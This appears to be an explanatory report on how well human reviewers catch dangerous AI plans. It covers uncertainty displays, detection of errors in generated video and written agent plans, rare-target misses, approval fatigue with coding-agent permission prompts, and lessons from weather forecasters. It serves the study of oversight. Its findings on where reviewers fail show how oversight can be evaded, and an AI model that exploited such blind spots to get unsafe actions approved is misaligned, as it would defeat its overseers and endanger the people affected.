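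According to Broad and colleagues, in 2004 the National Hurricane Center drew a circle around the storm's predicted position for each forecast time, with a radius equal to the average forecast error over the previous ten years. It then joined the outer edges of the circles to form the cone. The Miami Herald, in *Folks misunderstand hurricane 'cone of uncertainty,' study shows*, reports that the center now recalculates the cone every year from the past five years of errors.

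The cone on a hurricane forecast map shows where the centre of the storm may go, and the centre stays inside it only about two thirds of the time. The cone does not show the storm's size or strength, and dangerous winds can extend far beyond it. Every storm in a season gets a cone of the same width, however much the models disagree about that storm.

Broad and colleagues used interviews, newspaper articles, a government survey and 962 public comments to study how people in Florida understood the hurricane forecast cone. They concluded that some people who lived away from the central line, or just outside the cone, wrongly thought they were safe. Several television stations had removed the line because it made the forecast look too certain. The study does not show that the graphic changed how many people evacuated.

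Ruginski and colleagues (2016) found another misunderstanding when they asked people to predict the damage at different places along a hurricane's path. People shown a cone expected more damage at later times, when the cone was wider, while people shown a set of individual tracks expected less.

*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) followed this up with 179 students. Of those who saw a cone, 70% said that it showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw tracks. The tracks were better at showing that the forecast became less certain over time, but only 53% of those who saw them recognised this, compared with 39% of those who saw a cone.

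A reviewer may mistake the edge of a cone for a safety boundary. If a display drew the same kind of cone around a child's predicted position in the kitchen, the child would leave it about one time in three. The cone would also show only where the centre of the child's body might be, and a child can reach for a pan handle from outside it.

Individual tracks have a different weakness. Each is only a sample of what could happen, but people can read too much into its exact position. In another experiment, Padilla and colleagues put two oil rigs on a hurricane map and asked 43 students which would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast. People chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a track crossed only the closer one, and in 304 of 688 when a track crossed only the farther one. *The Powerful Influence of Marks*, a later study of the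 same effect, found that changing the number of tracks or explaining the display reduced the error, though the explanation did not remove it.

In the kitchen, this bias will probably make the reviewer take it seriously if one of the child's possible paths crosses the robot's route, which is useful if the danger is real. But if none of the paths shown crosses the route, the reviewer may think the gap is safe even though the child could walk through it.

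### Animated outcomes and plain numbers

A display can also show possible outcomes one after another. In 2015, Jessica Hullman, Paul Resnick and Eytan Adar tested hypothetical outcome plots, which are animations of random draws from a forecast. People who watched them were much better at comparing two or three uncertain quantities than people who saw error bars or violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution. For most questions about a single quantity, people did about equally well with all three displays.

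A reviewer of the pan plan also has to compare when the child reaches the crossing point with when the robot does, and both times are uncertain. But the method suits common outcomes better than rare ones. At two futures per second, showing 100 futures would take 50 seconds, and the two in which the robot scalds the child would be on the screen for one second in total.

In experiments published by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc in 2012, people acted as managers of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. People who received numerical uncertainty information with the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who received only a temperature. Advice about whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice together with the numbers produced the best results.

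The study that included the corn-pouring task, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also provides some evidence on how people respond to numbers about a robot's performance. Among 112 people recruited online, trust and confidence rose with the robot's success rate, as experts would expect. Participants also valued descriptions of failures, because these showed what could go wrong.

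The success rates in that study came from real trials, even when the researchers presented them as the robot's own estimates, so people were right to rely on them. A world model's percentages may be far less accurate. The study's descriptions covered only the most likely failure, which for the pan plan might be a splash on the counter. A safety display should therefore also describe the worst credible failure.

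### Three displays of the pan plan

The choice of display matters a lot for the pan plan. Suppose the child stays 3 metres from the robot in 98 of 100 futures, but walks into its path and is scalded in the other two. The table compares three ways of showing these futures.

| Display | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| One average future | Where the child usually is | The two futures in which the child is scalded |
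| 20 overlaid paths | The different routes the child might take | Often the dangerous route, and the time at which paths cross |
| "In 2 of 100 futures a child is scalded" | The harm and how often the model predicts it | How the accident happens, and whether the model is right |

The average is the most dangerous way to display these futures. The child's average distance from the robot is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 0, or 2.94 metres, which looks safe. Adding the spread does not help much. The standard deviation is only 0.42 metres, so a band of two standard deviations runs from about 2.1 to 3.8 metres. The accident, at 0 metres, is seven standard deviations from the average, far outside the band. These figures are correct, but they make the child appear to be always at a safe distance. Averages and bands work badly when the possible futures form two separate groups.

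Overlaying the predicted paths shows the different groups of futures separately. But 20 random paths, like 20 random clips, will usually miss the danger, so the program should always add the worst paths it has found and label them as deliberately chosen. It should also mark times along each path, because otherwise a child who crosses the robot's route ten seconds after the robot has passed looks the same as one who walks into the pan.

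The sentence is the best starting point because it makes the harm hard to overlook. Its main weakness is that "2 of 100" looks more exact than it is. If the program counted 2 accidents in 100 random rollouts, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and the model itself could be wrong by more than that. The program also counts only the scaldings it recognises. The sentence should come with a clip of each dangerous future and any warning that the scene is unlike the training data.

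Reviewers may also need help judging whether 2 in 100 is acceptable, because it may sound small. A robot that carried out this plan once a day would scald a child about seven times a year. Joslyn and LeClerc's results suggest adding clear advice to the number, such as "In 2 of 100 futures a child is scalded. The limit is 1 in 1,000,000. Do not approve."

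## How well people spot faulty plans and impossible predictions

Even with a good display, the reviewer has to recognise that something is wrong. Experiments have tested whether people can recognise three different problems: physically impossible predictions, plans that will fail, and plans that will work but hurt someone. A safety review depends mostly on noticing harm, but nearly all the evidence is about impossible predictions and failing plans.

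| What the reviewer notices | Example from the pan plan | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is physically wrong | The pan passes through the table | A physically possible future can still be harmful |
| The plan will fail | The counter is full, so the robot has nowhere to put the pan | A failed plan may be harmless, and a successful one harmful |
| The plan does harm | The pan reaches the counter, but the robot scalds the child on the way | The reviewer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable |

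### Impossible events in generated video

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 people with no special training could spot physical errors in generated video. The researchers gave five video models the first frame and a caption from real clips, and kept only cases where the generated version had a clear error, such as one object passing through another. The viewers watched an even mix of real and generated clips, each four to eight seconds long, and marked each as physically realistic or not. The first-person clips came from recordings of people working in their kitchens, so they are fairly close to what a kitchen robot's camera would record.

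J is the share of faulty clips that people flagged minus the share of real clips they flagged. It ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for third-person video and from 0.48 to 0.62 for first-person video, depending on which model generated the clips. People did much better than guessing but missed many errors that the researchers considered clear. They may have missed some because they were instructed to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear error.

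Viewers probably scored higher on first-person video because the models produced worse video from that perspective. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on less first-person footage and handled a moving camera poorly. If so, J will fall as the models improve, even if the viewers' eyesight and attention stay the same.

Viewers of the first-person clips were best at spotting errors in how things broke, bent or mixed, because the shapes looked wrong. They were worse at spotting errors involving flowing liquids, heat and friction, so a reviewer may miss the danger in the pan plan, which comes from hot water.

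An impossible event in a prediction can be a sign of danger. Zhang and colleagues describe generated video in which a dropped plate stays intact. A reviewer who doesn't notice the error will think that dropping the plate is safe, when the real outcome would be worse than the predicted one.

But physical errors are too common to identify dangerous plans by themselves. In a separate part of the study, 90 people with science or engineering degrees searched the generated videos for errors. They found at least one in 83% of the third-person videos and 94% of the first-person ones. Suppose that 90% of the kitchen robot's rollouts contain an error, whether or not the plan is dangerous. A reviewer who rejects every rollout with an error would stop 90% of the dangerous plans and 90% of the safe ones, for a J of 0. Errors help only if they are more common in rollouts of bad plans, as they seem to have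 been when Chi and colleagues asked people to pick out failed robot attempts.

The researchers tested ten AI models on the same clips. The best J was 0.19 for third-person video and 0.10 for first-person video, well below the human scores. Showing the models more frames or giving them time to reason made little difference. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and their developers have since replaced both with stronger ones.

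### Errors in robot video

Two studies from November 2026 cover robot video. In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) collected 761 generated videos of robots doing tasks such as pouring and using tools. Two people independently checked each video for five kinds of error: an object that moves before anything touches it, an object that appears or vanishes, an object that passes through a solid surface, a robot arm that bends, and a rigid object that changes shape.

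The two people agreed on 86% to 95% of the videos, depending on the kind of error, and settled the rest by discussion. This shows that careful viewers usually see the same errors, but any errors both people missed went uncounted because their final labels were used as the correct answers.

The labels show which errors a reviewer would meet most often. The robot's arm bent in 74% to 92% of videos from the three models built for robotics. Objects appeared, vanished or duplicated in 13% to 16% of these videos, and passed through a solid surface in 11% to 15%. A slightly bent arm probably has little bearing on whether a plan is dangerous, but a vanishing object could be the child. Reviewers would need training to ignore bent arms and take vanishing objects seriously.

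Software can help reviewers decide where to look. Gemini 4 Argon, a recent general-purpose AI model, examined 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and scored the video for each kind of error. Given one faulty and one sound video, it gave the faulty one the higher score 83% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. RoboProbe, which combines this kind of AI judgement with measurements of shape and movement, reached 89%.

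The comparison for solid surfaces is the most useful for designing a review. When the researchers gave the same AI model the same basic question but replaced the evenly spaced frames with ones that geometric measurements had flagged as suspicious, its score rose from 78% to 89%. An object may pass through a surface for only a few frames, so human reviewers would probably also benefit from a program that takes them straight to the suspicious moment. They would spend some time on false alarms, since each of RoboProbe's five checks also flagged between 8% and 18% of real recordings.

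In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked four people with robotics experience to rate about 2,000 generated videos on six physical criteria and on whether the robot did what it was told. They then tested AI models against 1,400 of these ratings. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with 71.1% of them, and a model trained on the remaining ratings agreed with 73.7%. The test contained roughly equal numbers of faulty and sound cases, so these figures correspond to J values of about 0.42 and 0.47.

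That is well above the best AI score in *Physion-Eval*, but the videos and questions were different. The ratings may also have been easier than average for an AI model. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra explain each error and dropped ratings whose explanations were wrong, so the test may be missing errors that are hard to put into words. As with RoboProbe, the study treated the human ratings as correct, so it can't measure how accurate the humans were.

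Chu and colleagues also found that a generated video can show a robot completing its task even when the physics is implausible. According to scores from their trained model, one video generator followed the instruction in 89% of its videos but showed plausible contact between the robot and the objects in only 39%. A video that ends with the pan on the counter is therefore weak evidence that the robot could put it there.

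### Watching a plan run

Robotics researchers were testing previews of robot plans before generated video was good enough to use. In 2019, Eric Rosen and colleagues published an experiment in which 32 people judged whether a robot arm's planned movement would hit blocks on a table. Some wore a headset that drew the moving arm over the real scene. Judgments made with the headset were 16% more accurate than those made with the next best display, and took 62% less time. The blocks did not move, so the headset only had to show the robot's own plan.

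In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) tested a preview that includes more of the robot's surroundings. Their software replaces each object in a robot's map of a room with a 3D model and uses a language model to work out what the robot can do with each object. It then runs the robot's plan in the resulting simulation.

The researchers asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed. For each plan, participants saw a photograph of the scene and a video. The video showed either the simulated run or the robot's map from several angles, with nothing happening in it.

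Three of the five plans broke a precondition, which is something that has to be true before an action can start. In one, a one-armed robot tried to open a fridge while already holding an object. In another, a short robot tried to put a traffic cone on top of a dumpster. The remaining two plans ran to the end, and participants had to work out whether the robot had stacked coloured blocks in the right order, which it had in only one of them.

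The simulated run improved accuracy by up to 18% on average for plans that broke a precondition. People may have needed the help because they imagined doing the task themselves. Someone with two hands can pick up a mug and then open the fridge, but a one-armed robot has to open the fridge first. For plans that ran to the end, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The gain is less impressive than it sounds because the simulation could display an error message when a plan broke a precondition, so participants could read the answer instead of working it out. All three plans of this kind were also failures, so a display that simply made people more pessimistic would have raised their score, and the experiment could not reveal any extra false alarms on similar plans that worked.

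A harmful plan is much more like one that runs to the end and leaves things in the wrong state than one that stops with an error. A kitchen robot could meet every precondition while carrying a pan across the room and still scald a child. The software would report no error, so the reviewer has to compare what happens with what people would want to happen. Only one plan in the experiment ran to the end with a bad result, which was a wrongly ordered tower of blocks. That is too little evidence to say whether a simulated run helps reviewers spot such plans.

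The simulation's pictures also didn't show changes in an object's state. When the robot switched something on, for example, the change appeared only in the text record. This would matter in a kitchen, where a pan of water would look the same before and after it boiled.

### Reading a plan in words

Many software agents present their plans as a list of steps, and two studies from 2025 measured how well people judge such lists. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant, based on the older model GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out. Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give the right outcome, and later whether they trusted the result.

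The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor step in while the assistant worked.

| Task | Plan | Assistant got the right result | People who distrusted the plan | People who judged the result correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 11% | 48% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 10% | 51% |
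| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 6% | 94% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 13% | 89% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 19% | 37% |

On average, these people distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, for a J of about 0.01, so their distrust had almost nothing to do with whether a plan was flawed. He et al. think the plans were convincing because they were neatly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

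The scoring was somewhat harsh on the participants because it counted the credit card plan as flawed, even though that plan led to the right result 78% of the time and trusting it was usually reasonable. The currency plan is a cleaner test because it never worked. It put the user's two transactions in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet only 11% of people distrusted the plan. Some flaws in a robot's plan will likewise be visible only to someone who knows the machine's limits.

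The currency task also gives some support for reviewing predicted futures, since outcomes seem easier to judge than lists of actions. Only 11% of people rejected the plan, but 48% rejected the result once they had seen it. Still, about half of the participants accepted a result with a transaction missing. The trip to Japan is less encouraging. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and most people trusted it anyway. They had to compare the result with a long list of requirements to notice the mismatch.

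Other participants, who could edit the plans, slightly improved the currency plan but made the correct plans worse. When people could edit the plan but not step in later, the alarm task succeeded 75% of the time, down from 95%. So if a reviewer of the pan plan changes the robot's route, the changed plan needs a new rollout and a new review.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), thirty people accepted or rejected plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Some of the plans came from a language model, and half of those were wrong. When participants saw only the plan, they judged 76% of the language model's plans correctly, which corresponds to a J of about 0.52.

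People probably did so much better here because the puzzle contained everything they needed. Anyone patient enough could find the mistake by following each ball from room to room. The plan to exchange currency looked complete unless the reader remembered how the assistant worked, and a written plan for carrying the pan might not include the child.

When the researchers added an explanation that stated whether the plan was right, accuracy rose to 88%, but about one judgement in eight was still wrong. This suggests that reviewers will miss some bad plans even with an accurate warning next to the rollout.

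In another version, people could ask the language model to rewrite the plan from a certain step onwards. Their accuracy was 69%, slightly lower than for plans they could not revise, but their average trust was higher, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.85. The study was small, and neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern held up, it would be dangerous, because the rewritten plan came from the same model and could be just as wrong. A reviewer who sends a plan back and gets a new one might feel that the problem has been dealt with and check the new plan less carefully.

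### Plans that work but do harm

No published experiment appears to measure how often people notice harm in an agent's own predicted futures when the plan otherwise succeeds. The contractors in Rahtz and colleagues' study marked unsafe moments in predicted video, but they knew beforehand which hazards to look for. The people in Rosen's experiment also knew to look for collisions with blocks.

*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two kinds of robot safety. Physical safety means avoiding collisions, and semantic safety means avoiding situations that are harmful by common-sense standards, such as throwing a sharp object towards someone. The survey describes both as underexplored in robotics applications of video models.

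In *PerceptTwin*, an AI model judged whether plans were correct and safe by reading a text record of what had changed in the simulation between the start and end of each plan. One task was to prepare some vegetables with a person nearby. The model judged a plan unsafe because the robot had used a knife within about 0.75 metres of the person. The user had asked for the vegetables to be sliced, so a plan could do what was asked and still put someone at risk.

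Gauthier and colleagues checked the judge's final answers by hand and found them accurate, apart from some confusion between "unsafe" and "incorrect" in a scene with a bomb. But there were only a few scenes, and they did not ask the 93 participants the judge's question about safety. Doing so would have provided the missing evidence with little extra effort.

*WAtcher* reports a larger test of a machine checker, which had to decide whether a robot's next movement would cause a hazardous event within about a second. It caught 94 of 100 hazards and raised 10 false alarms in 200 safe cases, for a J of 0.89. This is much higher than any of the human scores above, but the task was narrower, since the checker had learned from examples of particular hazards and looked only a moment ahead. If the child gets off the chair five seconds before the pan arrives, a one-second check will detect the danger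 too late for a person to review it.

Human scores on other tasks are a poor guide to how well people would notice harm. Some harms should be much easier to spot than an error in physics. Almost anyone who sees a robot spill boiling water on a child will stop the plan. But a reviewer who is watching whether the pan reaches the counter may not look at the child. The kitchen example is also unusually simple because everyone agrees that scalding a child is bad. With a software agent, the harm might be an email that reveals a colleague's illness, and the reviewer would have to know that the illness was a secret.

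### When danger is rare

Most of these experiments showed people a far higher proportion of faulty cases than a real reviewer would see. Half of the clips in *Physion-Eval* and half of the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* were faulty, and four of the five plans in *PerceptTwin* failed. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so real reviewers may miss more faults than the participants did.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which people searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-ray images of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The pictures were no harder to search, but people who rarely found a tool became quicker to decide that a picture didn't contain one.

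Suppose a reviewer watches 1,000 rollouts of the pan plan, 20 of which show the child in the robot's path. The reviewer would overlook the child in one or two of those 20 at the miss rate for common targets, but in six at the rate for the rarest targets. A reviewer who did well in a test with many dangerous clips could therefore do much worse at work.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that people who see few targets mostly become more reluctant to say that one is present. They miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms, so J may fall less than the hit rate does. In the pan plan, fewer false alarms do little to make up for more misses, because overlooking the child is far worse than stopping the robot for no reason.

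Showing reviewers the worst futures that a search can find might reduce the problem, because they would then see danger often. But if most of the frightening clips turn out to be impossible or extremely unlikely, reviewers may get used to dismissing them.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

The best recent figures on routine approval come from coding agents, which ask permission before they run commands or change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when its coding agent, Claude Code, asks too often, people keep clicking "approve" and eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The company calls this approval fatigue.

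In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so the high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Testing whether people are paying attention requires giving them dangerous requests and counting how many they stop.

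Hyrax, a software website, describes such a test in its coverage of the change. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated classifier that makes the decision in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. If the testers rejected harmless commands 3% of the time, about as often as ordinary users reject requests of all kinds, their J would be around 0.11.

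A command is harder to judge than a predicted future, because the reviewer has to work out its consequences. A rollout that showed the deleted files or the scalded child would probably raise the hit rate. But it wouldn't stop the hit rate from declining over a session, because reviewers can also click through clips without watching them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that people may misunderstand the risk in a request, or approve a suggestion because the agent presented it confidently.

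Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with about 3% of requests to take individual actions. It concludes that developers read plans carefully and approve single requests by reflex. This is plausible, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they spot faulty plans. Asking for changes to a plan also takes little effort, because the work hasn't started. For the kitchen robot, the figures suggest that a person should approve the whole route with the pan once, and software should check each small movement.

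## What human forecasters add to computer forecasts

Most people in the experiments on spotting faulty plans had little or no practice at the task. Weather forecasters are a better test of what practice can achieve, because they judge computer predictions every working day and then see what the weather does. For decades they have improved on the raw output of weather models, but on average they are little or no more accurate than the best automated forecasts. The evidence is more encouraging for rare, dangerous weather, which is closer to what a reviewer of AI plans has to catch.

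### How a forecaster uses guidance

Human forecasters start from a computer forecast, called guidance. Meteorologists at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, interpret this guidance alongside observations of the atmosphere. For example, if a model put this morning's rain 50 km too far north, a forecaster has reason to doubt where it puts this afternoon's rain.

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes the routine at a US national forecasting centre. To forecast rain, forecasters studied observations of moisture and rising air, compared several models, and drew the expected rainfall on a map by hand. Observations mattered most in the first 6 to 12 hours. Beyond 36 hours, forecasters relied almost entirely on blends of models. They also corrected for a model's known faults in certain kinds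 of weather, and threw out strange results such as a tropical storm that only one model predicted.

A reviewer of the pan plan could work in much the same way, comparing the start of the rollout with the live camera and recalling that the world model tends to lose track of children behind cupboard doors before approving or stopping the plan. A reviewer who sees only the rollout can't make that comparison.

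### Gains over raw and corrected forecasts

Novak and colleagues scored forecasts of heavy rain, meaning at least an inch (25 mm) in 24 hours, with the threat score:

$$\text{threat score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The score is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms, so a perfect forecaster scores 1. The reviewer who watched 1,000 rollouts of the pan plan, with 15 hits, 5 misses and 49 false alarms, would score 15/69, or about 0.22. One of the main US models scored 0.14 for next-day rain in 1993 and 0.25 in 2012. A score of 0.25 means three misses or false alarms for every hit.

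The table shows how the forecasters compared with different kinds of guidance.

| Forecast | Guidance | Result for the forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, next day | Two US models | 20% to 40% better |
| Heavy rain, next day | European model | 5% to 15% better |
| Heavy rain, next day | Several models combined and corrected by software | No significant difference in 2012 |
| Highest temperature, 3 to 7 days ahead | Statistically adjusted US model | 4% to 9% better |
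| Highest temperature, 5 to 7 days ahead | Corrected average of the European ensemble | Significantly worse |

The forecasters issued their rain forecasts three to seven hours after the single models' results came out, so they could use newer observations. This doesn't fully explain their advantage, because their temperature forecasts were 4% to 5% better than a version of the US guidance that came out four hours after theirs. At the rate the US model was improving, it would have taken about 13 years to match the forecasters' 2012 score for heavy rain.

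The automated forecasts in the third and fifth rows did well because software had taken over part of the forecaster's job, which is to remember a model's usual mistakes. For temperature, the software kept a running estimate of the model's error at each place and subtracted it from the next forecast:

$$B_{\text{new}} = 0.98 \times B_{\text{past}} + 0.02 \times B_{\text{latest}}$$

Here $B$ is the estimated error, and $B_{\text{latest}}$ is the error in the most recent forecast. If a model is always 2 degrees too warm in one valley, the estimate settles at 2 degrees and the software removes the error. The estimate needs about 34 daily updates to cover half of a new error. If unusual weather causes an error that lasts three days, the software corrects less than 6% of it by the end.

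Novak and colleagues therefore think human judgement can add more to forecasts of unusual weather than to everyday ones. The same is probably true of predictions about the kitchen. Software could learn that the world model draws children 20 cm too far from the robot and correct for it, but the first time someone spilled oil on the floor, it would have no past errors to learn from.

In 2005, Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass compared a year of US National Weather Service forecasts at 29 locations with statistical forecasts based on three models. A simple average of the three statistical forecasts matched or beat the human forecasters at nearly all locations, and a weighted average did better still. Compared with the statistical forecasts, the human forecasters did best on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal.

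Jacobs and Landman (2019), in *Adding value to numerical weather predictions for the aviation industry*, found that human forecasts for South Africa's main airports were generally better than a model's raw output. But raw output is the easiest kind of guidance to beat. Developers who want to know whether a human reviewer adds anything should test the reviewer against their best automated checker, because almost any review will look useful compared with no check.

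### Official hurricane forecasts and AI guidance

The most recent test comes from hurricane forecasts, because forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using AI weather models in 2025. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts with the computer forecasts available to the forecasters, including the average of an ensemble from Google DeepMind. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre in 2025, converted to kilometres.

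| Days ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 3 | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
| 4 | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
| 5 | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

DeepMind's errors in the Atlantic were 15% to 18% smaller from one to three days ahead, though the report calls this advantage slight. The five-day figures are less certain because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific, many for the same storms.

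The gap continued into 2026. By early September, DeepMind's five-day forecasts had errors up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

The forecasters could often see DeepMind's prediction before they issued their own, so these results don't compare a person working alone with a machine. At most ranges, the forecasters would have been more accurate on average if they had copied that prediction. However, they didn't know at the start of 2025 that the model would do so well. Some AI models were not reliably available in time that season, and the center was still testing them.

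Forecasters also had good reason to be careful with AI models in general. WPLG Local 10 reports that the European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025 but was worse than a simple historical average at predicting storm strength. In August 2026, the European centre introduced a correction that cut this error to about a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the model's single forecast, so anyone using the AI ensemble still had to remember that it made storms too weak.

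The human forecasters did better on strength. Their errors were about the same as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and smaller at every range in the eastern Pacific. A reviewer could similarly improve some parts of a prediction and worsen others. For example, it might be best to accept the world model's estimate of where the pan will be in five seconds but question its estimate of how much water will spill.

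In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the National Hurricane Center's official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The center's 2025 results contradict this for storm track accuracy.

The claim about consistency has more support. From 2023 to 2025, official forecasts changed less from one update to the next than the main models available throughout those years. Forecasters limit these changes on purpose because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted track was more accurate on average but shifted more between updates. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

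Consistency matters less in the kitchen, where the reviewer usually makes one decision about one plan. It could even be harmful if the reviewer approved an early version of the plan and then hesitated to change their mind when a new rollout showed the child.

### Small improvements and rare failures

Average accuracy may also be the wrong way to judge a forecaster. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, a personal essay by Brooks, uses US temperature forecasts from 1993. The computer guidance was within 5°F (2.8°C) of the actual temperature 85% of the time and within 10°F more than 98% of the time. A city has 730 forecasts of daily highs and lows in a year, and Brooks estimates that a person could make a big difference to about 14 of them.

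He imagines two forecasters with special knowledge. Forecaster A knows when the guidance is exactly right and leaves it alone. On all other days, A moves it by 1°F in the right direction. Forecaster B changes the guidance only when it is wrong by more than 10°F, and then gives exactly the right temperature.

Brooks scored both with the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. A reduced this error by 17.4% and B by 11.1%. But hardly anyone would notice A's changes, while B would prevent the mistakes that lead people to bad decisions, such as driving to work on roads they didn't expect to be icy.

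Correcting the forecasts for a few bad days can substantially reduce the total error. B cut the root-mean-square error by 11.1%, which multiplies the total squared error by 0.889², or 0.79. B therefore removed 21% of the squared error by changing less than 2% of the forecasts, while A removed 32% but had to change most of them.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 plans the kitchen robot makes would scald a child. One reviewer suggests slightly shorter routes, which cuts the average delivery time from 20 seconds to 18. Another leaves the routes alone but stops 15 of the 20 dangerous plans. A developer who looks only at average delivery time will reward the first reviewer and see no benefit from the second. The developer should instead count how many dangerous plans each reviewer stops and how many safe ones they interrupt.

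Small changes can still matter near a threshold. Brooks makes an exception for temperatures around freezing, where one degree can determine whether a road is icy. In the kitchen, a 10 cm change could be crucial when the child is next to the pan, though it is trivial when they are across the room.

The main weakness of the example is that B always knows which forecasts are badly wrong. Real forecasters have to work this out, often with little help, because the models tend to fail in the most difficult weather. Stuart, Market and colleagues, in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, a 2006 summary of discussions among forecasters, also note that forecasters have a limited ability to recognise when they can improve on the guidance.

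Novak and colleagues partly tested whether forecasters improve on computer forecasts. Forecasters' small changes to the computer's temperature forecasts reduced the error by about 5% on average. Changes of at least 8°F (4.4°C) were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%.

This suggests that forecasters have some ability to recognise bad guidance, though they are far from being Forecaster B, since a 15% improvement leaves most of the error. The result also covers only the cases in which forecasters chose to act. The most important cases for a safety review are those in which they left badly wrong guidance alone, and the result doesn't show how often that happened.

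Hurricanes that suddenly strengthen are a closer match for the scalded child, because they are uncommon and very dangerous. The National Hurricane Center defines rapid intensification as an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in 24 hours. In the Atlantic in 2025, these cases made up about 10% of all forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues report that, among storms that rapidly intensified between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts had a higher hit rate and threat score than the models in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

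This is probably the best evidence in the record that experts can improve on computer forecasts in rare, bad cases. But DeepMind's model was new in 2025, so the three-year comparison was mainly with older models. It also leaves out storms that never intensified rapidly, so it doesn't count any false alarms about them. Forecasters still made serious errors. In 2025 they underestimated how quickly Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico.

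Part of the forecasters' advantage may come from having more information. Forecasts of Atlantic storms were more accurate when US coastal warnings were in effect, which the center attributes to extra observations, including those from aircraft that fly into the storm. These observations also improve the models, but they let forecasters see for themselves how the storm is changing. A kitchen reviewer would have a similar advantage if they could watch a live camera feed that the world model doesn't use.

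### Experiments on forecasters' judgement

Experiments on how forecasters reach their judgements suggest that much of what they do is simple enough to automate. In 1989, Thomas Stewart and colleagues published a study in which meteorologists forecast hail from a limited set of information about each storm. A formula that multiplied each piece of information by a fixed weight and added up the results could closely reproduce their forecasts:

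$$\text{forecast} \approx w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

The $x$ values describe the storm, and the $w$ values show how much the forecaster relies on each $x$ value. The formula captured most of the meteorologists' skill. It matched their forecasts better than an expert system, which is a program that follows written rules meant to imitate an expert's reasoning.

If the same is true of a kitchen reviewer, a formula based on the child's distance and speed and the water's temperature could reproduce most of their verdicts. It would also give the same verdict on the same case every time, which a person might not do at the end of a long shift. For routine dangers, the formula might then work better than a human reviewer.

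The hail study doesn't show that a formula could replace all of an expert's judgement, because the meteorologists had only limited information and so had little chance to notice anything the researchers had not thought to include. A person watching the video might react to a puddle that a formula with no term for wet floors would miss.

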